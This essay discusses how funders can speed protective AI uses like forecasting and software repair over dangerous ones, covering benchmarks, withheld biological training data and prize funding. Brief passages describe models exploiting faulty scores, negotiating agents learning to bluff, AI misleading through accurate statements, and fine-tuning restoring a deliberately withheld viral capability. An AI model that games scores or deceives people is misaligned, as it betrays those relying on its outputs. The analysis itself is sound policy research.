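General models may already contain some of the knowledge that protective uses need. Forethought imagines an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop good theories about the world but show its developers only price predictions. Researchers are working on ways to draw out this knowledge, and on ways for people to check claims they could not have produced themselves. This work should help most where the truth is hard to verify, and less in programming, where people can already test code by running it. Funding this research might therefore considerably improve forecasting tools without making the base model much better at building things.

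The differences that make understanding separable also make it harder to improve. Training works best when a developer can score huge numbers of attempts quickly, and nobody can quickly score advice about a ten-year policy. METR's finding that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding fits this explanation. Forecasting and programming can probably advance at different speeds, but so far programming has advanced faster.

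Virology skills look easier to hold back than programming skills, because they depend on specialised knowledge and developers can leave some biological data out of training. The separation would be incomplete, because a tool for forecasting epidemics requires some knowledge of how viruses spread, and one for designing vaccines requires much more.

### Advancing repair over attack

Repairing a flaw and exploiting it take largely the same skill. Anthropic says the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. The table adds the later steps in the repair tool example.

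| Step | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Necessary | Necessary, unless someone has already published it |
| Developing an exploit | Confirms that the flaw is real and shows how serious it is | Necessary |
| Writing a repair | Necessary | Can reveal the flaw once published |
| Getting the repair accepted and installed | Necessary | None |

Defenders also benefit from a model's ability to develop exploits, which seems the obvious ability to suppress. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits, because a model can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and the security company Palo Alto Networks both found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to fix first. Without the ability to develop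 exploits, the imagined repair tool would send maintainers more false alarms.

Patches also help attackers find the bugs they fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug". A model that speeds up patching therefore also gives attackers more patches to learn from.

AI's ability to find software flaws and its ability to exploit them can still improve at different speeds. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit development with Mythos Preview but could not tell how much better the model had become at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported many more flaws, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. In this case, exploit development, the skill attackers need,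 seems to have advanced further. Researchers also measure defence much less than attack. Only one of the cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected deals explicitly with defence, by testing how well models write rules for detecting attacks.

Protective and dangerous uses may be easier to separate in persuasion than in cybersecurity. Forethought suggests comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. It cites a test in which 2024 models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths. Developers could widen this gap by building tools that break an argument into steps people can check, so that users learn to distrust claims without such support. Developers can train models on the difference between truth and falsehood, but they have no comparable difference to use for exploits, because an exploit written to test a hospital's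 defences may be identical to one written to attack it.

For software flaws, then, the best opportunities lie outside the shared skill, in work that attackers have no use for, such as explaining a flaw clearly to a maintainer, testing that a repair has not broken anything else, or getting a hospital department to install updates within a day. Companies can also give different groups of users different access to the same abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes one model released in two forms with different safeguards. Both approaches can improve lead time even if the deep view is entirely right about the base model.

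### When work on an application speeds up AI in general

An application that can be sped up separately from the matching danger can still speed up AI as a whole. Successful negotiation software, for example, may add to the excitement about AI and attract investment, which speeds up general progress. It may also draw talented people away from other AI work, which slows general progress. Forethought expects the effect of negotiation software on general progress to be very small.

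Tools that automate research are different, because a method that works in one field may carry over to another. Programming is the clearest case, since AI companies use it to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, but the increase has very likely helped somewhat. A better general programming tool developed to repair hospital software would also help the people training the next base model. Tools for automating AI safety research carry a similar risk, because an agent that can run a safety experiment can probably run other experiments.

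Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what people would do with the extra time. Forethought compares the benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI in general arrived later. Let *a* be the number of months by which the work brings the application forward, and *s* the number of months by which it brings forward AI in general. Let *V* be the value of having the application for an extra month, and *K* the value of an extra month to prepare for advanced AI. The work is worthwhile if

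*a* × *V* > *s* × *K*

Suppose a grant brings a negotiation tool forward by four months and AI in general by a day and a half, or 0.05 months. The grant is worthwhile unless an extra month of preparation is worth more than 80 times as much as an extra month with the tool. If a grant instead brings a research tool forward by four months and AI in general by two months, it is worthwhile unless a month of preparation is worth more than twice as much as a month with the tool. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate *s* with much confidence, but the comparison shows why someone who puts a very high value on extra time might support negotiation software and oppose a tool that automates research.

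If better models reach everyone earlier, lead time stays the same, but there is less time for preparations that do not depend on the model, such as passing a law or agreeing a treaty. Measuring lead time alone would miss this loss. Forethought also expects that forgoing AI applications will mean giving up more as they become more important in the world.

Work that speeds up other uses of AI is often work that would happen anyway. Forethought advises against research on training models with artificial data, even though it might help produce AI forecasters with no knowledge of recent events. The research would be so useful for AI in general that others will probably do it. Funding it would therefore speed up forecasting only slightly, and might speed up everything else too. Getting hospitals to install software fixes doesn't speed up other uses of AI, and is less likely to happen without outside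 support.

Forethought notes that an application sometimes becomes the foundation for the next generation. A system of AI delegates that began as negotiation software might turn into a general method for coordinating AI agents, which AI companies could then use for their own research. A funder would therefore have to re-estimate the spillover as the application developed.

### A proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities

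Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes building this separation into an international agreement. Most proposals for a joint international project to develop advanced AI safely, including MacAskill's own earlier ones, would bar anyone outside the project from training a model above a certain size. MacAskill objects that this limit would prohibit the most helpful AI capabilities along with the most dangerous.

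He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a threshold of computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The runs must also aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. A company could still train a very large model for cancer screening or forecasting.

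AI research comes first on the list because MacAskill thinks that fully automating it, and the extremely fast progress that would follow, would cause most of the other dangers. Superintelligence would soon replace systems that people could easily control, and governments would have little time to deal with the other technologies it produced. A small lead over rivals could also become decisive. If the rule prevented or delayed that acceleration, people would have more time to handle the other dangers.

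MacAskill suggests two ways to apply the rule. Companies might need permission for every training run above the threshold, which they would get if they were trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Alternatively, anyone could train a large model, but it would be illegal to produce one that meaningfully improved that automation. He thinks the permission system is more restrictive but less risky.

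He thinks either could work because so few companies can afford such large runs. The international project could test models at intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies. Companies caught breaking the rule might lose the right to train models, and their staff might go to prison, while those that obeyed could still make large profits.

The other half of the proposal encourages helpful capabilities through measures such as subsidies. MacAskill's examples include forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation and help finding agreements. He would like AI to become superhuman in these areas before more general or dangerous systems arrive, much as it already is at chess and go. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use these tools. Some of the tools would be valuable even if a rival had them, because an AI that finds mutually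 beneficial treaties helps both sides.

MacAskill worries that the rule in his plan might not cover every sufficiently dangerous capability, and that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of material). He concedes that these problems may be too hard to solve, but thinks the benefits of helpful AI could justify a slightly greater risk from dangerous AI.

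Mythos Preview strengthens the worry about coverage because, if Anthropic's account is right, a company can give a model a dangerous skill without trying to. A promise not to try would not have prevented that, so a permission system would have to be based on what models can do as well as what their developers intended. The prohibition is already based on what a model can do, but a company might discover that its model was illegal only after paying for most of the training. Tests during training would reduce this problem if they covered the right skills. The proposal also leaves open whether cyberattacks count as potentially catastrophic, and a ban on models that can carry them out would also cover many of the models that find and repair software flaws.

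Conversion after training may be even harder to control. Fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original run, so it would fall below a threshold designed for the largest runs. A company can refuse requests to fine-tune a model for prohibited work only until it publishes the model for anyone to download. Outsiders may not even need to train the model further, because a good scaffold can sometimes supply a missing ability, as the proprietary one did in the test of 41 flaws. The rule would therefore have to cover the release and later use of permitted models, and inspectors would have to look far beyond the handful of companies MacAskill has in mind.

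One reader of the note doubted that anybody could clearly define AI that can meaningfully do AI research. MacAskill answers, in effect, that the law punishes financial fraud without specifying every form it can take. But fraud involves deception, and a court can usually examine the harm afterwards. An AI company might openly train a model to write better software and find that it had also automated much of its own research. By then, the acceleration the rule was meant to prevent might have begun.

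The rule's threshold is especially unclear because companies already use AI for much of their programming. If an eightfold increase in code counts as a meaningful improvement, the rule would ban products already in general use. If only full automation counts, the rule might take effect too late. Measuring the effect is difficult even with a company's cooperation, as the dispute over METR's study of Anthropic showed. Companies would also have more reason to test the rule's limits than MacAskill assumes, because the prohibited skill overlaps with programming, which they are eager to sell.

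Limits on what a model will do for its users may be easier to apply than limits on what it can learn. Anthropic already lists "frontier LLM development safeguards" among the protections on Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of its model. Such safeguards can restrict outsiders, but they do not stop a company from using the unrestricted model in its own research, where MacAskill expects the dangerous acceleration to start.

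The part of the proposal that encourages protective uses does not depend on solving these problems. A government can pay for better forecasting without deciding where programming ends and AI research begins, though it does have to decide what a good forecast is.

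## Datasets, benchmarks and training signals

Developers who want to train a model to make good forecasts need a way to recognise them, and other protective applications have the same need. A funder can speed up the development of an application without building it by supplying examples of good work or a reliable way to score it. Developers can also slow dangerous applications by withholding the data that a model would need to learn the relevant skills.

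### From examples to a usable skill

Someone first has to collect examples of the task and their outcomes. In forecasting, an example might be the question of whether a ceasefire will last until June, with the outcome known by June. Developers then turn the outcomes into a score that a computer can calculate. They can train a model against the score, as in the repair tool example, or leave the model unchanged, try different prompts, search tools and combinations of models, and keep whatever scores best. A hobbyist can afford this kind of selection. Either way, developers have to check that the skill carries over to questions they did not use, and then to the decisions people want help with.

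An automatic score that developers can trust is more useful than a large volume of data. A model trained on a thousand old reports by political analysts will learn to write like the analysts and repeat their mistakes. With a score, a model can learn from millions of its own attempts. Forethought gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner, so no expert had to grade the games.

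If the score is faulty, further training only makes the model better at exploiting the fault. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, or "bots", found a small example. Some of its questions had whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but let forecasters spread their probability over decimals as well. A few bot makers put all their probability on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate. Metaculus had to change the format of those questions.

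Public benchmarks also attract developers who may have no interest in safety, because a high rank impresses customers and a clear target is fun to pursue. Whoever designs a popular benchmark therefore influences far more work than they pay for. For example, hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, which had a prize pool of $50,000.

### Scoring a forecast

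Most researchers score forecasts with the Brier score:

*Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²*

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives three events probabilities of 90, 70 and 20 per cent, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, so the Brier score is about 0.047. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. A forecaster who was certain that all three events would happen would be right about two of them but score 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent.

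The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so. Exaggerating to 90 per cent gives a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Training against the Brier score therefore teaches a model to report its real uncertainty.

A forecaster can get a low score without knowing anything about the individual questions. If one event in ten happens, answering 10 per cent to every question will score 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model's score with the base rate (how often the events happen overall), and compares models with each other only on questions that both answered.

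### Leaked answers and slow ones

Old forecasting questions are plentiful. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* samples 3,000 of the more than 600,000 finished questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. But a model's training text may include news of how an old question turned out, or its search tool may find an article from after the event. Developers would then learn little from a high score about how well the model forecasts.

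Tests on past questions can also look larger than they are. One test in *AIA Forecaster* used 322 market questions, with forecasts made at five dates before each question was settled, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The five forecasts for each question depend on the same outcome, so they provide much less evidence than forecasts of five separate events would.

Asking about future events removes the leak. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with some questions taken from prediction markets and others generated automatically from databases, according to Epoch AI. The drawback is that outcomes take time to arrive. A new system has to wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main ranking, and nobody can train this year's model on the outcome of a ten-year forecast.

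Forecasting companies can test models on past events instead of waiting for new ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they give a model a snapshot of the data from before an event, change its instructions or sources, and see which version would have done better. Human forecasters can't retry a question this way because they can't forget the outcome. Forethought would like developers to train highly capable models only on old data, so that they could test much longer-range forecasts the same way.

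Leakage means that a collection of past questions soon goes out of date. A question settled in early 2026 is a fair test for a model whose training data ends in 2025, but probably not for that model's successor. Another advantage of a system that generates questions automatically is that it can replace the outdated ones.

### AI systems against skilled human forecasters

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were still clearly ahead of AI on ForecastBench in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had the best AI score, 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017, or roughly a year of progress, and projected from the trend that AI would catch up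 in November 2026.

AI seems to have caught up sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it settles on a forecast. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. The institute's test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far above the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually use for statistical significance.

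The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions up to two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, although they do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

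ForecastBench entrants also see the market price for each market question, so a system can score fairly well by repeating it. On the benchmark's index, perfect forecasts earn 100 points and answering 50 per cent every time earns 50. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that repeating the price would earn 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models earned 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 after seeing it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 5.7 and 4.7 points more than a copier would. Dominus gives those two results more weight than the correction implies, because other people had singled them out before his analysis.

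Metaculus has a fresher human baseline. From January to April 2026 it ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could talk to each other, while the bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts. For an event that happened, the bot team's score is

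*100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)*

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows the forecast from the bots that would produce each average score if the professionals had said 80 per cent and the event had happened.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast |
|---|---|---|
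| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals were significantly ahead in three of the first four tournaments and in neither of the last two. The two groups may still differ despite the small gap, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, equivalent to a bot forecast between 76 and 82 per cent. The best individuals still seem to be human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. Even so, the change since 2025 is very large. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems might not pass its professionals until mid-2027.

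In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and bots, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches, but they are consistent with the results of stricter tests. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

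The improvement comes partly from better base models and partly from work on the application. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which give different models the same short prompt. The best one came second out of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 the following spring. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. That is a useful lead in a field where forecasts can be checked, but a public funder could not have claimed credit for all of it, because good forecasts are profitable. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of Preseen saying that hedge funds are the quickest buyers.

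### Whether the skill carries over

Policymakers usually want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and the institute is working on a benchmark to test this.

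Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If a weak economy helps the opposition to win an election and then lasts into the following year, the opposition's victory will predict a weak economy without having caused it. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build up civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure what the decision caused. They can't do this with a real election, and it is not yet clear how much they can learn from a score in Freeciv about forecasts of real policies.

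AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Some experts think these misses are one long correlated error that may not continue, while others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates doesn't work for AI. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) makes the more general point that base rates help least with some of the questions that matter most. A government could therefore have a tool that predicts next month's petrol price very well and still not know how much to trust its forecast of the next model's effect on biological weapons.

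### Fields without a quick answer

Forecasts are relatively easy to score, because events eventually show which were right. Scenario planning, which explores how a situation might develop under different choices, has no such check. Forethought notes that nobody can tell whether a scenario about 2030 is informative until 2030. Developers can test a tool on historical situations or compare the near-term parts of its scenarios with forecasts, but the tool might pass both tests by producing coherent stories that miss what drives events.

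Forethought suggests collecting known decision-making mistakes so that an AI system can learn to warn against similar ones. Each record would have to include what the decision-maker knew at the time, or the model would learn to criticise people for failing to predict the future. For research, Forethought suggests saving working notes and conversations as well as finished papers, because papers leave out most of the failed attempts and a research model has to learn when to abandon an idea. Neither collection comes with an automatic way to score a model's answers, so both would probably help less than the same amount of work on a field where answers are easy to check.

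Forethought also proposes benchmarks for negotiation tools. In a simple version, two AI delegates might each receive a private list of what their side values and then bargain. The scoring program has both lists, so it can calculate the best possible deal. If that deal is worth 100 points to the two sides together and the delegates agree on one worth 80, they have missed a fifth of the possible benefit. The score is quick to compute and hard to dispute, but real governments seldom know their own preferences so exactly. The designer would also have to choose the reward carefully, because a delegate that earned points only for its own side might learn to bluff.

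Tests of honesty can avoid some of the difficulty of deciding what is true. An evaluator could ask a model the same question while posing as different audiences and count the contradictions, or look for evasiveness when an answer affects the developer's commercial interests. A computer can do much of this, but a model that told everyone the same falsehood would pass. Forethought's 2024 essay also describes an experiment in which people answer questions about a topic after discussing related ones with an AI. If they do systematically worse after the conversation, the AI may be misleading them, even if each of its statements was accurate. This experiment is slower because it needs human participants, but it measures the harm directly.

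### Withholding biological data

Biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released one such model, Evo 2, in 2025. When training it, the institute left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants. The institute's tests showed that the model was poor at tasks involving those viruses, as intended.

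Anyone can download Evo 2, a genome model trained without certain viral sequences. In the 2025 preprint *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues recovered part of the missing ability by training it further on viral sequences. Excluding data may work better for models trained on text. For *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a language model's training data, and the model then resisted a considerable amount of further training on such text. It could still use the information when given it in a prompt. Leaving data out makes a dangerous skill harder to acquire, and how much harder depends largely on how easily an outsider can get the missing data.

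Biosecurity researchers have proposed controlling biological data as well as AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 policy article in *Science*, proposes keeping most of the data open and sorting the rest into levels with increasingly strict conditions. The strictest level would cover a small amount of data that could teach a model how a dangerous pathogen's genes affect its behaviour. Approved researchers could still work with this data in secure computing environments.

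Tiered access does little to protect data that thousands of people have already copied, so it is most useful for unpublished experimental results. It also slows down defenders, because vaccine developers would have to apply for access too. Tiering improves lead time only if it delays attackers more than defenders, so approving legitimate researchers quickly is almost as important as restricting access.

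### Who benefits from a published dataset

A funder who pays for protective data has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets every defender use the data, but it lets everyone else use it too. For example, a forecast of how a rival would react can help one government avoid a war and help another choose when to start one. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. Forethought worries that the people who can afford the most computing power will buy the best foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre everybody else.

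Companies often keep their data private. Mantic, a British forecasting company, supplies its AI with paywalled datasets that general models cannot easily reach, according to Hindustan Times. A public funder could share sensitive data only with vetted defenders, though this would reach fewer of them. Or it could choose data that attackers have little use for. Records of which software repairs maintainers accepted, and why they rejected the others, would be much more useful to the builders of a repair tool than to a criminal.

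Funding a dataset achieves little if companies would have collected it anyway, even if it outlasts several models. Companies already have good reasons to pay for short-range forecasting questions about markets and politics. Hedge funds are less likely to pay for conditional questions about public policy, forecasts covering several years, or honest measures of where forecasting tools fail, so a funder who pays for these is more likely to produce something that would not otherwise exist.

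## Grants, prizes and promises to buy

Funders can support useful work that companies neglect with push funding, paid in advance (grants), or pull funding, paid for results (prizes and promises to buy). If a project fails, the funder loses the money it gave as a grant, but under pull funding the developer bears the cost. Developers will therefore take part in pull funding only if the reward is large enough to make up for that risk.

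The choice depends partly on who knows whether a project can work. The builders of a repair tool usually know more about its chances than the official who reads their grant application, and they have an incentive to sound confident. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) presents pull funding as a way around this problem, because the funder does not have to pick the winning project. A team that privately doubts its idea is unlikely to spend its own money trying to win a prize.

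Pull funding works only if the funder can describe success beforehand. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends prizes for technical problems with a clear goal, and says prizes also bring prestige and talent to a neglected subject. Fixing a flaw without breaking the program is a fairly clear goal, but understanding better how AI models reach their answers is not, and a funder who wants that will probably have to choose some researchers and pay them. Small teams may also need money at the start. However large the prize, a university group that cannot pay its engineers for two years will not enter a contest that pays at the end.

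### The arithmetic of a promise to buy

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a stated standard. The funder usually tops up the price of the first units sold. In return, the company agrees to supply later units at a lower price, which the website Invest in Results calls the "tail price".

Let *F* be the cost of developing the product and *p* the chance that it works. The company expects to sell *Q* units, each of which costs *c* to supply and for which buyers would pay *b*. With a top-up of *s* per unit, the company breaks even on average if

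*p × Q × (b + s − c) = F*

The smallest top-up that will persuade it to start is therefore

*s = F / (p × Q) − (b − c)*

Suppose a company needs $6 million to develop a repair tool for hospitals and has a 30 per cent chance of success. If the tool works, the company expects to sell 4,000 annual subscriptions at $5,000 each, and each will cost $2,000 to supply. Without help, its expected return before development costs is 0.3 × 4,000 × $3,000, or $3.6 million. That is less than the $6 million it would have to spend, so it does not start. The formula gives a top-up of $2,000 per subscription. The funder has to promise $8 million but pays only if the tool works, so the expected cost is $2.4 million. A grant of $2.4 million would fill the same gap, but the funder would have a 70 per cent chance of paying for a tool that fails.

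The top-up is very sensitive to what the company believes, as the table shows with the same invented numbers.

| What the company expects | Top-up per subscription | Total promise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent chance of success, all 4,000 sales | $2,000 | $8 million |
| 15 per cent chance of success | $7,000 | $28 million |
| A rival will take half the sales | $7,000 | $28 million |
| One chance in four that the funder will not pay the top-up | $2,667 | $10.7 million |

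Competition is expensive for the funder here because each company must recover its own development costs from fewer sales. Kremer and colleagues accept that rival suppliers can keep later prices down, but warn that when the technology is still far from ready, rewarding several suppliers weakens the incentive to be first.

The promise has to be binding because of what economists call the hold-up problem. Once the company has spent its $6 million, it is better off selling a subscription for $2,500 than not selling it. Hospitals and ministries know this and can bargain the price down. A company that expects this will not spend the $6 million.

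### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known trial of the idea targeted pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed, and companies were testing others that covered the strains in poorer countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and in 2009 Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, launched the commitment.

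Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year secured 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, which it received as a subsidy on its first sales. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. Linking the money to capacity prevented a lone supplier from building a small factory and slowly collecting the whole fund, as it could have done with a plain subsidy per dose.

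By 2018 nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the vaccine, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, report an estimated 700,000 lives saved.

Some activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues answer that the price had to be acceptable to companies, which might also want to recover the cost of a factory or fear that richer countries would demand the same discount. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk of the companies refusing, though this depends on what else the savings could have bought. The activists still had a point, since both companies later continued at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of them would probably have joined for less.

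It is harder to say whether the commitment sped anything up. Over a similar period, Gavi also bought vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But this compares two different vaccines, and Kremer and colleagues say they have no valid counterfactual.

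The commitment probably did little for invention. Invest in Results points out that companies had already done most of the research, because a similar vaccine sold well in industrialised countries. In the terms used for AI applications, the money mainly shortened the adoption lag, largely by getting factories built. Software needs no factories, and a repair tool costs almost nothing to copy, but computing power and people to install the repairs are scarce. A government that followed the vaccine scheme too closely might pay for 4,000 subscriptions that hospitals never used.

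### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented use of pull funding for a protective AI application is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year prize contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced it in 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. DARPA had held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system, explains that the earlier contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. The new one used real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The organisers planted flaws in it, most of them written for the contest so that AI models could not have seen the answers in training.

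DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where the top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The contest was also partly push funding, because each finalist received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for using AI models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by some of its organisers and competitors.

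The finalists' systems then ran unattended for about 143 hours and earned points for four kinds of submission.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw is real, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct judgment on whether another tool's warning is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

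The organisers based these weights on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A repair was worth three times as much as a proof, so the contest gave the most points for work that only defenders need. A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Wrong answers lowered a system's score only slightly. If half its submissions on a challenge were wrong, it lost 6 per cent of its points for that challenge.

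The organisers corrected some of their mistakes between rounds. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a repair only if that team had first proved that the flaw existed, which handicapped teams that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. For the final, the organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs. They also held three unscored rounds so that everyone could find problems early.

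DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent.

Many of the planted flaws were not very difficult to find. Zhang and colleagues later found 34 of the 63 using only fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Six of the seven finalists found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models, which could work out what kind of input would get past a program's checks.

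The ranking reflects reliability more than the quality of the teams' techniques. Team Atlanta won mostly because its system kept running, scoring 392.8 points against 219.4 for the security company Trail of Bits, which came second. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori both stalled partway through, probably on a program that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori would have come second if it had submitted fewer wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. A hospital would also value reliability over sophistication.

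The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these and 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 and 12 repairs. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, counts 27 flaws. Her organisation, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, helped check the flaws and report them to the programs' maintainers. Some of the flaws were not security problems under the projects' own rules, and maintainers had already fixed others.

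DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and compared it with the hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. This comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they are, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, repair, judgment or linked report as a task, so one flaw could account for several tasks. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired. A single buyer would pay less, because the teams duplicated one another's work. Neither average includes salaries or prizes.

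### What became of the systems

Teams had to agree to release their systems publicly before they could accept a prize, and all seven did. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that seven months after the final, the systems were still largely unusable by anyone except the teams that had built them. The systems relied on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed, and the winning one needed more than 20 cloud machines. Three teams had published stand-alone versions, but nobody could easily combine the best parts of different systems.

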